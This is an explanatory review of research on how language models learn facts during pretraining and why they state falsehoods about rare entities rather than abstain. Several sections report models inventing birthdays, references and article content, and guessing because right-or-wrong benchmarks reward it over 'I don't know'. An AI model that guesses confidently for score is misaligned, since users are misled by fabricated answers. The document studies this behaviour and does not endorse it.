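In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) continued training half-finished OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on their ordinary data, but added invented passages, such as one about the fortieth government of Mars under a prime minister named Zorgon. They inserted 40 of the passages verbatim ten times, once every 100 training steps. They inserted another 40 on the same schedule but reworded them each time, and a final 40 only once.

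The team then measured the probability the models assigned to the last words of test sentences. Some sentences were copied from a passage, some reworded a sentence from it, and some combined information from several places in it. The models did not have to answer questions, so the results show whether a fact became more probable but not whether a model would have stated it.

Each exposure raised the probability within a few dozen steps, and then it fell until the next exposure. Copies raised it more than paraphrases did, even on the reworded sentences. But the 7-billion-parameter model lost the gains from copies faster than those from paraphrases, and about a thousand steps after the last exposure, the probability was similar for both.

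Forgetting followed a simple rule. If t₁ and t₂ are two numbers of steps since the last peak, then:

share of the gain lost between t₁ and t₂ = a × log₁₀(t₂ / t₁)

When the 7-billion-parameter model had trained on 500 billion tokens and was tested on sentences taken from the passage, *a* was 0.25 for copies and 0.21 for paraphrases. The model therefore lost about 50% of its gain from copies and 42% of its gain from paraphrases between step 10 and step 1,000. The difference was smaller on reworded sentences (0.25 versus 0.23).

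This difference did not hold across model sizes and batch sizes. In the 1-billion-parameter model at the same stage, the gains from paraphrases faded slightly faster than those from copies. The larger model showed no consistent difference with smaller batches (a batch is the set of texts that a model processes before each adjustment of its parameters). The paraphrases may also have had a disadvantage. GPT-4 was instructed to write them concisely, and the published example leaves out a sentence about the wellbeing of Mars' inhabitants that is needed for one of the test sentences. Ten paraphrases of that passage therefore repeat some of its content fewer than ten times.

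Chang and colleagues suggest that faster forgetting explains why deduplication improves models. Their results support this only weakly, because deduplication reduces ten copies to one rather than replacing them with ten paraphrases.

### Why rare facts may never accumulate

If gains fade, the interval between exposures matters as well as their number. Chang and colleagues extrapolated their forgetting curves to the point where the gain would be gone. For the 7-billion-parameter model, trained on identical copies and tested on reworded sentences, that point would come after about 95 billion tokens. The researchers call the longest interval that still allows learning the "learnability threshold". A fact that recurs within this interval becomes slightly more probable each time until the model eventually produces it, but the model never learns a fact that recurs less often, however long training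 lasts, because each gain disappears before the next exposure.

If appearances of a fact can be at most 95 billion tokens apart, the fact would have to appear about 16 times, evenly spaced, in a training run of 1.5 trillion tokens. By this estimate, a model would learn Tollan's birthplace from 500 copies of the notice, which would come 3 billion tokens apart, but not from ten independent obituaries, which would come 150 billion tokens apart.

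The threshold is very uncertain. The team measured forgetting over only about 6 billion tokens and extrapolated the curve about fifteenfold to reach the figure of 95 billion. At other stages of training, and for paraphrases, their estimates for reworded sentences ran from 72 to 295 billion tokens. With batches a sixteenth of the usual size, the estimate fell to about 3 billion. They did not test any of these estimates by spacing exposures that far apart, and they expect the true threshold to differ from fact to fact.

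### Reciting a fact without being able to use it

The OLMo models had already been trained on at least 170 billion tokens of varied text before they were trained on text about Zorgon. *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.1* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023) instead trained small models from scratch, only on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography has six sentences, which give the person's birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. Allen-Zhu and Li then trained the model on questions about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested it on questions about the other half, whose biographies had also been in its training data.

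| Biographies of each person | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One text | 9.7% |
| Five wordings, sentences in the same order | 41% |
| One wording, sentences in five different orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, each with the sentences in a random order | 96.6% |

The models trained on one text per person could reproduce the biographies almost perfectly but failed the questions. More repetition did not help. A model with 682 million parameters, trained on the same texts 1,350 times, answered hardly any questions about the people in the test.

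Although the models averaged 9.7% overall, they got 33% of the birth dates right and did poorly on most other facts. The birth date was always the first fact after the name. Next-token training lets a model use everything earlier in the text. If Forger's employer always follows the same birth date, city and university, a model can learn to predict the employer from that whole string instead of from her name, but a question contains only the name.

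Allen-Zhu and Li tested this explanation by training a simple classifier to read each fact from the model's internal state partway through a biography. When the model had trained on one text per person, the classifier identified the employer about 2% of the time until just before the employer's name, where accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. When the model had trained on five texts per person, with different wording and fact order, the classifier almost always identified the employer correctly, even before the biography had mentioned any of the six facts. So the model had learned from the varied texts to connect the employer with the person.

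"Mira Tollan was born in Askevik" puts the town directly after the name, which makes the fact easier to learn. A model trained on many copies of a notice containing that sentence might therefore learn her birthplace but be unable to answer questions about a prize mentioned four sentences later.

Copies became far more useful when the training data also described other people in varied wordings. The researchers added five reordered biographies for each of another 100,000 people, whom they called celebrities. Accuracy on the people with only one text rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although their biographies had not changed. With more natural biographies written by a Llama model, accuracy rose from 10.0% to 76.3%. Text from Wikipedia and books did not have this effect, so the added text apparently has to resemble the biographies. Mixing questions about half of the people into the training data from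 the start also worked. With one text per person, accuracy on the other half was 86.6%.

Identical copies may therefore still teach usable facts. They failed when every fact of a given kind came in one fixed form, but web text gives the birthplaces of thousands of people in many wordings, and it also contains quizzes and lists of questions. A model trained on web text has probably learned how to get from a name to a birthplace before it reads about Tollan.

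### How much a model can store

In part 3.3, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how many such facts fit into a model. They counted in bits. One bit settles a choice between two equally likely options, and a choice among 200 cities takes log₂ 200, or 7.6 bits. Their invented people have 67,200 possible birth dates, 200 birth cities, 300 universities, 100 subjects, 263 employers and 2 pronouns, so one person's facts come to:

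log₂(67,200 × 200 × 300 × 100 × 263 × 2) ≈ 47.6 bits

The place of work adds nothing because it follows from the employer.

Increasing the exposures to each fact from 100 to 1,000 only doubled what models of very different sizes could store, from about 1 bit per parameter to about 2. None exceeded 2.3. At 47.6 bits per person, a model with a million parameters could hold about 21,000 people after 100 exposures and about 42,000 after 1,000. The model must also learn which of 160 million possible names appear in the data, which takes another 12 or 13 bits per person and lowers the totals to about 16,000 and 33,000.

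In these experiments, each exposure usually had a new wording. When the researchers instead used one fixed text per person and repeated it 1,000 times, the models stored almost as many bits. Identical copies therefore count as exposures when measuring whether a model has stored the information. But the researchers note that questions can extract almost none of what a model learns from such uniform data, so the same model can pass a recitation test and fail a quiz.

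The numbers also depend on what else the model reads. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed the biographies with seven times as much "junk" text that contained no useful facts. At 100 exposures, storage of the useful facts fell 20-fold. Applied to the million-parameter example:

| Exposures to each fact | Junk text | Bits per parameter | People stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | None | About 2 | 33,000 |
| 100 | None | About 1 | 16,000 |
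| 100 | Seven times as much as useful text | About 0.05 | Fewer than 800 |

With junk text mixed in, even 1,000 exposures stored slightly less than 100 exposures did without it. Adding a special token to the start of every useful text reduced the loss from 20-fold to twofold, and the researchers compare this to putting "wikipedia.org" before each Wikipedia paragraph. Web collections are more like the mixture than the pure biographies, so 100 exposures on the web may store much less than they did in the pure biographies.

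### Exposures early and late in training

How much an exposure helps can also depend on when it comes in training. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained models on synthetic biographies and found that learning had three phases. Performance plateaued in the middle of training, before the models acquired precise facts about individuals. During that plateau, the models formed the attention circuits (connected parts of the network) that they later used for recall.

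Zucchet and colleagues report that the plateau was shorter when some people appeared much more often than others. One likely reason is that a model can learn the general skill of recall from a few frequent people and then use it for the rest, much as training on the celebrities improved recall of people with a single biography. In that case, the frequent entities in web text make each mention of Tollan more useful, even though they also take up most of the training. The models began to hallucinate at the same time as they began to recall facts.

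### Reading the same text again and again

In *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*, Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024) trained models for up to 200 passes on a database that contains each fact once, without paraphrases, as a subject, a relation and an object (for example, an album, "track" and a song title). The models needed 20 or more passes to get close to the lowest error rate possible for their size.

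The test gave the subject and relation in exactly the training format and asked for the object, so the model only had to recite. This made it an easier test than Allen-Zhu and Li's questions. The largest and longest-trained model still gave a wrong object about 5% of the time for facts it had read up to 200 times. The rate fell to about 1.5% when the model always chose its most probable answer, but the model then left out more of the valid answers to questions that have several. Models that made many passes over the training data also eventually got worse at facts outside it, some of which they could have inferred.

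Repeated passes gave much worse results in an experiment with real text. In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2026) further trained three finished chat models on the latest versions of 9,171 Wikipedia pages about 100 people and places. Recall of facts about frequent entities improved for a pass or two, then dropped, then sometimes recovered. The models learned little about the rarer entities, though even these each appeared in at least 1,000 documents of OLMo's original training data.

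The researchers then trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model for 100 passes on the main pages of those 100 entities. They scored it by the share of words in the correct answers that also appeared in its own answers. The score peaked at 37% to 38% after three to five passes, then fell to between 20% and 23%, even though the model kept getting better at predicting the pages. When it could read the right page while answering, the same model scored about 60%.

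This doesn't necessarily contradict Hron and colleagues, whose models improved for 20 passes or more. Mousavi and colleagues' model had scored about 30% before the extra training, so by the end it had lost more than the new facts. It may have partly lost the ability to answer questions, since its general abilities also declined. Mousavi and colleagues also trained only a small set of added parameters and used batches of two texts, and in Chang and colleagues' experiments small batches made models forget faster. The Mousavi result is a good reason not to update a chat model by training it repeatedly on the same pages, but it is much weaker evidence about the effect of copies in a model's original training data.

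### When no single example may have much influence

Differentially private training weakens the effect of each exposure by limiting how far any one training example can change the model and adding random noise to every adjustment. This is meant to keep an outsider from telling from the model whether a particular example was in the data. The strength of the protection is measured by ε, with smaller values meaning stricter privacy. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) tested how often a fact must appear under these conditions.

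Researchers invented facts about places such as Zephyria and trained GPT-2, a small, older model, on them for 15 passes. Each fact appeared 1, 3, 7, 15, 30 or 60 times per pass, always in the same words. They counted a group of facts as learned if the model, given the start of each sentence, put an average probability of at least 50% on the right ending.

Without noise, a pretrained GPT-2 learned facts that appeared once per pass, or 15 times in all. At ε = 30 it needed 60 appearances per pass, or 900 in all. At ε = 13 and below it learned nothing, even from 900 exposures. For ε = 1,311, a setting so loose that it gives almost no formal privacy protection, the paper's text gives two thresholds for the pretrained model, 7 and 30 appearances per pass. A GPT-2 that started from random parameters needed 30 appearances per pass at that setting and learned nothing at stricter ones. Each threshold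 is based on only five facts, so the exact numbers matter less than the size of the change.

One might expect a private model to leave out the rare facts it failed to learn. Ramesh and colleagues found that such models stated falsehoods instead. In a separate experiment they trained GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles and had it write an article for a given title. Another model then checked each claim against the real article. For 124 topics in AI, most of them too recent for GPT-J's original training data, the share of supported claims was:

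| Training | Supported claims |
|---|---|
| Before training on the new articles | 32.9% |
| Without privacy | 37.7% |
| ε = 16 | 33.8% |
| ε = 8 | 31.6% |

AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system that searches for better algorithms. When asked for an article about it, the private models described a shooter video game with weapons and missions. The model trained without privacy also got it wrong, writing that AlphaEvolve generates molecular structures. Human annotators checked a sample of 30 articles and also found fewer supported claims in the private model's output.

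The table suggests that privacy mostly cancelled what the model would have gained from the new articles. GPT-J made about as many unsupported claims before training on them, and the small drop below that level at ε = 8 may be chance. The models also could not abstain, because they had learned to write an article for every title. The experiment therefore shows that weakening the exposures does not lead a model to make fewer claims, but not that privacy creates a new tendency to fabricate.

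### When does a copy count as an exposure?

In the synthetic experiments, whether identical copies count depends on how the model is tested. They count if the model only has to complete a sentence from its training data. GPT-2 learned about Zephyria from such copies, and Hron and colleagues' models learned most of their database. If a question is worded differently from the training text, copies count only once the model has learned to connect that kind of fact with a name, either from varied texts or from questions about other people. These were small models trained on little or nothing besides the synthetic data, so their percentages do not carry over to a commercial model, though the dependence on other people's biographies may well carry over.

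There is less evidence from natural training data. Chang and colleagues come closest because they used a real training run, in which ten copies did about as well in the end as ten paraphrases. But the passages were invented, and the team measured only probabilities. Tencent's comparison of filters also suggested that a few copies of real text help, but it included no paraphrases.

The first several copies of the notice about Tollan probably help a model trained on the web to answer where she was born, especially if no other page says so. Further copies probably help less, because a model that can already recite the notice gains little from training on it again, while an independent article would give it a new way to connect her name to the town. None of these experiments measures how many copies of a real text would help as much as one such article.

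## Why does a model state falsehoods about rare entities instead of abstaining?

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. Kalai's birthday is in autumn. The rarity of his birthday in the training data may explain why the model did not know it, but not why it gave a date instead of abstaining.

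### Calibration and the facts a model has never seen

Developers train a chatbot in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict ordinary text, and the result is called a base model. In post-training, developers teach it to answer questions, follow instructions and sometimes abstain. Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that under certain conditions a base model must state falsehoods even if its training data contains none.

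Their theorem covers arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from a rule. One of their examples is that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria for lunch last Tuesday. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) uses the publication year of *The Shining*, 1977, as an example. But a model could learn the rule behind 572 < 120,523 and apply it to numbers it has never seen, so the theorem gives no reason to expect errors in such comparisons.

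The main condition is calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance of rain. Kalai and Vempala apply the idea to the statements a model generates, whatever their wording. If a model is calibrated, all the statements it generates with a probability of one in a million also have an average probability of one in a million in natural text. This requirement is weak, because a model that gave every plausible statement the same probability would meet it and almost always be wrong.

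Suppose the training data contains 1,000 mentions of birthdays. In these, 200 people appear once and another 100 appear eight times each. The monofact rate is the share of mentions whose fact appears exactly once:

monofact rate = 200 / 1,000 = 20%

The denominator is the number of mentions, not the number of people. Two thirds of the 300 people appear once, but they account for only a fifth of the mentions.

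The monofact rate also estimates how much is missing from the sample, measured as the chance that the next mention will be of a new birthday. I. J. Good published this estimate in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. Here it is 20%. A mention picked at random from the 1,000 can stand in for the next one, and its birthday is new to the other 999 only if it is one of the 200 that appear once.

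A calibrated model that writes birthday statements freely must give about 20% of its probability to birthdays outside the sample, because they make up about that share of natural text. But it has no information about which dates are true, and 364 of the 365 possible dates for each person are false. If it wrote 1,000 statements, about 200 would be new, and on average fewer than one of the new statements would be true.

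These falsehoods concern people who are missing from the training data. The 200 people who appear once matter here only for estimating how many people are missing. A model could recall all 300 birthdays and still make up birthdays for the missing people.

The model could also avoid inventing birthdays by repeating only those it had seen. But then it would give 100% of its probability to statements that make up only about 80% of natural mentions. Its miscalibration, roughly the share of probability in the wrong place, would be 20 points.

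### The bound

Kalai and Vempala's simplest bound holds with a probability of at least 99%:

hallucination rate ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − 300 × |F| / |H| − 7/√n

F is the set of true statements of the relevant kind, H is the set of plausible false ones, and n is the number of training documents. A model's rate of false statements is at least the rate at which facts appear exactly once in its training data, minus any miscalibration and two error terms. The first is small if plausible false statements vastly outnumber true ones, and the second is small if there are many training documents.

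The proof makes several assumptions:

- The training documents are independent samples from a world that does not change.
- Everything in them is true, and each contains at most one arbitrary fact.
- There are many more plausible falsehoods than facts.
- After training, every statement the model has not seen is equally likely to be true, and none is expected to be more common in future text than another. (A weaker version allows limited differences.)
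- The model writes without a prompt.

The assumption of error-free data makes the result stronger, since false training text would only add errors. The other assumptions restrict the result more. For instance, if Alexa Wilkins ate the same lunch every day, a model could guess what she will eat next Tuesday.

The birthday sample illustrates the Good–Turing estimate, but the bound guarantees nothing about it. With 1,000 mentions, the last term is 0.22, which exceeds the monofact rate of 0.20. A larger sample would not help, because with only 364 false dates for each true one, the third term alone is 300/364, or 0.82. The bound works better for statements such as lunch reports, which have far more false versions.

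The 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues solves this problem with a bound for questions that have one correct answer each. It also allows for prompts and for "I don't know", both of which the earlier theorem left out:

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The singleton rate is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples, N. E is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, and δ measures miscalibration. With a singleton rate of 20%, 364 wrong dates per person and no miscalibration, the guaranteed minimum is:

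| Training examples | Error rate of at least |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | No guarantee |
| 1 million | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 18.0% |

The guarantee applies when questions come up as often as they do in the training data. Users would see more errors if they asked mostly about obscure people, and fewer if they asked mostly about Einstein.

In this model of training, some questions in the data are answered with "I don't know", and a base model learns to abstain about as often as those answers appear. Ordinary text contains few of them. Kalai and Vempala remark in a footnote that a sentence seldom breaks off with "actually never mind, I have no idea". A writer who doesn't know someone's birthday usually leaves it out, so the text that follows "was born on" is nearly always a date.

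### Why generating is harder than judging

Kalai and colleagues derive their bound by turning a language model into a judge of whether statements are valid. They imagine a test in which half of the items are true statements from the training distribution and half are random errors. The judge accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where E is the set of all plausible errors. They then prove that:

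error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V| / |E| − δ

V is the set of valid statements. If the judge accepts a false statement, the model gives that statement a probability above 1/|E| and so will sometimes produce it. If the judge rejects a true statement, the model gives it a probability of at most 1/|E|. A calibrated model must give these low-probability statements, as a group, about as much probability as they have in real text. Most statements in the group are false, so most of what the model produces from it will be false too. The factor of 2 appears because true and false statements each make up half of the test.

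The argument also covers errors unrelated to rarity. DeepSeek-V3, asked ten times how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, answered 2 or 3 each time. The researchers attribute this to a poor model of the task, since DeepSeek-R1, which spells out the word before answering, reliably gets it right.

The argument depends on base models being nearly calibrated, which Kalai and colleagues expect from ordinary pretraining. Suppose a model gives 90% of its probability to a group of statements that makes up 80% of the text. Reducing the group's probability would lower the training loss, so training tends to correct the mismatch. OpenAI found GPT-4 well calibrated after pretraining and less so after post-training, but it measured this on a multiple-choice exam, where calibration is much easier to check than in freely generated statements.

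### How far the theorem reaches

Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for models to invent references to books and articles, because most publications appear in the training data more than once. Even uncited papers turn up in CVs and indexes. But Smith and colleagues' study of 38 models showed that models do invent references, and Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as another cause. The theorem also cannot explain most of the wrong answers in Kandpal and colleagues' study, since even the trivia facts that BLOOM often got wrong usually had at least a hundred relevant documents. The theorem gives a minimum for only one kind of error, and failures to store or retrieve facts that did appear add to that minimum.

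Duplicates can make the Good–Turing estimate too low. Suppose another website copies every page in the birthday sample. There are now 2,000 mentions and nobody appears exactly once, so the monofact rate falls from 20% to zero, even though just as many people are missing as before. Deduplication would bring the rate back to 20%. The estimate needs independent documents, and Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that real training data contains duplicates. A low monofact rate in data full of copies is therefore a poor measure of how many facts a model would have to invent.

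Miao and Kearns point out that miscalibration is hard to measure outside artificial data because it depends on the true distribution of facts, which nobody knows, so they tested the relationship on small models trained on synthetic statements. *Innovation* (2026) notes that if some unseen facts may be much more common in future text than others, one of the error terms grows with the number of training documents, and the bound no longer constrains anything once the collection is large enough. The paper then proves a stronger version of the claim that some hallucination must occur, along with new minimum rates.

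Results like these do not show that hallucination is unavoidable, although many people have read them that way and *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) defends that view. Kalai and Vempala had already written that their theorem should not be read this way. The paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a counterexample. A program with a calculator and a fixed database of questions and answers could reply "I don't know" to everything else and never state a falsehood. This does not contradict the theorem, because the program would not be calibrated to ordinary text. OpenAI's blog post about the paper says more briefly that models can abstain when uncertain.

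The counterexample shows that hallucination is not logically inevitable, but such a program would be of little use. Other theoretical work, cited by Kalai and colleagues, finds a trade-off between avoiding invalid output and producing the full range of valid output. A developer can always reduce false statements by making a model abstain more, but it is hard to do this without also losing correct answers.

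### Tests that reward guessing

Post-training could teach a model when to abstain, and it does reduce some errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that it doesn't go far enough because developers want high scores on tests that give no credit for abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined scored answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which "I don't know" may score below a fairly good answer with an invented detail.

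Under right-or-wrong scoring, even a random birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, and abstaining has none. The researchers propose to state a confidence threshold, t, in each question's instructions. A correct answer would earn one point, "I don't know" would earn zero, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points. Guessing then pays only if the chance of being right is above t. For a model that is 30% sure of its answer, the expected scores are:

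| Stated threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score if it answers | Score if it abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 50% | 1 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 75% | 3 | −1.8 | 0 |
| 90% | 9 | −6.0 | 0 |

(The paper gives the penalty for 75% as 2, but its formula gives 3.)

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* calls for this scoring in the main benchmarks, not only in special tests for hallucination, because otherwise a model that abstains honestly would drop in the rankings that developers care about. Web search does not remove the incentive to guess, since a guess still scores better than abstaining when the search finds nothing. In a talk of the same title, Vempala (2025) went further, saying that post-training makes matters worse by penalising "I don't know" as heavily as an error. According to Georgia Tech's notice *Evaluating Large Language Models for Accuracy Incentivizes Hallucinations*,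 *Nature* was due to publish a version of the work under that title.

The arithmetic is right, but it shows only what a model should do to maximise its score. The 2025 paper does not compare models trained under each scoring rule, so it cannot show how much of today's guessing comes from benchmarks. Developers also have other reasons to discourage abstention, since users dislike assistants that often decline to answer.

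### A familiar name can switch off a refusal

To abstain at the right time, a model needs some internal sign that it lacks the answer. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for one in Google's Gemma 2 models. They used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal state into many separate features. Some features were active for basketball players, films, cities and songs that the model could answer questions about, and others were active for ones it could not.

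When the team artificially strengthened an "unknown entity" feature, the chat version of the model refused questions about entities it knew. When they strengthened a "known entity" feature, it made up details about entities it would otherwise have declined to discuss. They had found these features with autoencoders trained on the base model, which suggests that the model gained the ability to distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones in pretraining, and that post-training connected this ability to refusal.

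Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features for declining to answer are active by default when a user asks a question, and features for known entities suppress them. The model answered basketball when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declined to answer for Michael Batkin, an invented name. When the researchers activated the known-answer features during the question about Batkin, the model consistently answered that he plays chess.

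The same mechanism can fail without any intervention. The researchers asked Claude to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, or to say "I don't know". It named a famous image recognition paper that other people wrote. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who worked on the study, it declined to name a paper. The researchers suggest that Karpathy's name was familiar enough to suppress the refusal, although the model could not recall a paper of his.

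A model's familiarity with a name is a poor guide to whether it knows a particular fact about that person. A model trained on the 500 festival programmes that list Mira Tollan without her birthplace might recognise her name and invent a town, whereas it would have abstained if it had never seen her name. If so, extra mentions that omit the fact in question could increase false statements, and models could make more of them about entities of middling frequency than about the rarest ones.

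This is still a hypothesis. Neither team compared the features with how often each name appeared in the training data, which would be the obvious test. The Claude study also relies on a few worked examples, and Anthropic reported that its tracing method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts it tried. The interventions show that recognising a name can cause a model to answer, but they don't measure what share of ordinary errors arises this way.

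### Teaching a model answers it does not know

Post-training can also accidentally teach a model to guess. Developers often fine-tune a model by training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as questions with correct answers. If the base model hasn't already learned an answer, the example trains it to produce a specific answer that it had no basis for, instead of training it to state what it has learned.

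Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this with Google's PaLM 2-M. They sampled the model's answers to thousands of factual questions and sorted the facts by how reliably it got them right. They then fine-tuned it on equal-sized sets that contained different shares of facts it had never answered correctly.

The model learned the unfamiliar facts more slowly than the familiar ones. As it learned the unfamiliar facts, it began to get other questions wrong that it could previously answer, roughly in proportion to the number of unfamiliar examples it had learned. Stopping training early avoided most of this damage, because by then the model had learned mainly the familiar examples. Kalai and colleagues summarise the finding by noting that hallucination can fall at first and rise later.

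In these wrong answers, the model misrecalled facts from its original training data, so the fine-tuning harmed its recall as well as its willingness to abstain. That willingness still mattered, since when Gekhman and colleagues replaced the answers to the unfamiliar questions with "I don't know", longer training no longer lowered the model's accuracy on the questions it chose to answer.

How a model responds to unfamiliar questions also depends on the responses it was finetuned to give to unfamiliar examples. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found that the less familiar a test question was, the closer the model's output came to the typical response it had learned for unfamiliar examples. The model guessed in the same style if those examples had ordinary answers, but abstained if the researchers had relabelled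 them with "I don't know".

This fits the behaviour of Ramesh and colleagues' private models, which had learned to write an article for every title and invented one for AlphaEvolve. It also means that a correct training answer can teach a model to guess. An example that correctly gives Tollan's birthplace as Askevik trains a model that has never read about her to name a town without knowing the answer. To avoid this, developers have to find out what a model knows before they write its training examples, and a set that suits one model may not suit a smaller one.

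### How often leading models guess

If guessing depends on post-training as well as knowledge, models of similar ability should differ in how often they guess. They differ enormously on Jackson and colleagues' AA-Omniscience test, whose hallucination rate leaves out the questions a model answers correctly. The first three rates below come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), published in October, and the last two from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published in November:

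| Model | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% |

GPT-6.2 Astra's high rate is not a sign of ignorance, since only Claude Fable 5.2 was more accurate on the same test.

A model's hallucination rate can also fall without a large gain in accuracy. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, the rate fell from 92% to 51% while accuracy rose only modestly, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Small models can have low rates too. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate in an earlier Artificial Analysis ranking, at 1%. OpenAI argues that it may be easier for a small model to recognise its limits. For example, a model with no knowledge of Māori can decline every question in the language, but a model with a little knowledge has to estimate which of its answers are reliable.

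At least one prominent ranking, Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, now takes guessing into account by including AA-Omniscience as one of its nine tests. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes that model's high score partly to fewer hallucinations. Including such a test is close to what Kalai and colleagues asked for, though most of the other eight tests may still reward a guess.

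The published rates do not separate questions about rare entities from questions about frequent ones. A model with a rate of 59% might guess mostly about names it only partly recognises, as the Karpathy example would suggest, or about everything. Sorting the questions by how often their subjects appear in open training data would help show which is true.

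## When do frequent entities cause errors about rarer ones?

Suppose ten documents in a model's training data say that Mira Tollan was born in Askevik, and 10,000 say that other poets from her country were born in Oslo. If the model gives Oslo as Tollan's birthplace, ten documents may have been too few for it to learn the fact. Alternatively, it may have learned the fact, but its association between poets and Oslo was stronger. These explanations, rarity and competition, predict different effects if the training data changes:

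| Change to the training data | If rarity causes the errors | If competition causes them |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as many documents about Tollan and about the Oslo poets | Fewer errors about Tollan | About as many errors |
| Ten times as many documents about the Oslo poets only | About as many errors | More errors |

The co-occurrence counts that Kandpal and colleagues used cannot separate the two, because they cover only documents that mention the right answer.

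### Knowledge overshadowing

When asked for a famous singer in North Korea, a language model answered "Kim Jong Un", the name of the country's leader. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to explain knowledge overshadowing. The model associates "North Korea" so strongly with Kim that the word "singer" hardly affects its answer.

To measure the effect, they use pairs of true statements that share most of their words but have different answers. One kind of statement is common in the training data and the other is rarer. The relative hallucination rate, R, is:

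R = P(common answer, given the rarer prompt) / P(common answer, given the common prompt)

If a model gives the common answer to 90% of the common prompts and wrongly gives it to 45% of the rarer ones, R is 0.5.

The researchers trained models from scratch on statements made of randomly chosen tokens, and varied one of three things at a time:

- **Relative popularity, P:** the number of common statements divided by the number of rarer ones, from 2 to 100.
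- **Relative length, L:** the length of the whole prompt divided by the length of the part that distinguishes it, from 1 to 100. "A famous singer in North Korea is" has seven tokens, of which only "singer" is distinctive, so L is 7.
- **Model size, S:** from 160 million to 13 billion parameters.

R rose in a straight line with the logarithm of each one. For popularity, the law is:

R = α log(P / P_c)

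Here α and P_c are fitted constants. Raising popularity from 2:1 to 20:1 therefore adds as much to R as raising it from 5:1 to 50:1. The laws for length and size have the same form. The team then used these laws to predict error rates in models fine-tuned on invented facts. The predictions were off by an average of 8.0% of the actual rate, which would mean predicting 54% when the actual rate was 50%.

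Zhang and colleagues argue that a more dominant fact can override another fact even when the other isn't rare. However, their main experiments change the ratio between the two kinds of statement and don't test what happens when both become more frequent at the same ratio.

The finding on model size is surprising, since larger models generally recall more rare facts. The models compared came from several families, so they differed in more than size. Random tokens also give a large model none of the related knowledge that might help it distinguish two real people.

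The team's remedy, CoDA, changes how a model chooses its next token. It removes a word from the prompt and checks whether the probabilities change. *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2024) had already used this test: if removing a condition makes little difference, the rest of the prompt is overshadowing it. CoDA then scores most candidate tokens by:

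score = log P(token, given the full prompt) − log P(token, given the prompt without the word)

Suppose the word "singer" lowers the probability of "Kim" from 40% to 30% and raises the probability of a real singer's name from 0.5% to 5%. Kim is the likelier answer with or without the word, but the singer's name gets the higher score because the word makes it ten times as likely.

On one part of the team's overshadowing test, CoDA raised Mistral 7B's accuracy from 21.6% to 49.5%, which still left about half of the answers wrong. The largest gains on two other tests were from 28.8% to 41.9% on completing proverbs with an unusual last word, and from 8.5% to 26.8% on questions about passages that contradict what the model learned in training. CoDA gives the model no new facts, so the gain on the overshadowing test suggests that the model could often produce the right answer but ranked a wrong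 one higher.

### Judging a statement by memory

A model can also answer from memorized training data instead of from the text in its prompt. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (McKenna, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested whether three models could tell when one statement follows from another. For example, "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" implies that he is a politician from Texas, but "George Bush resided in Texas" does not, even though the conclusion is true.

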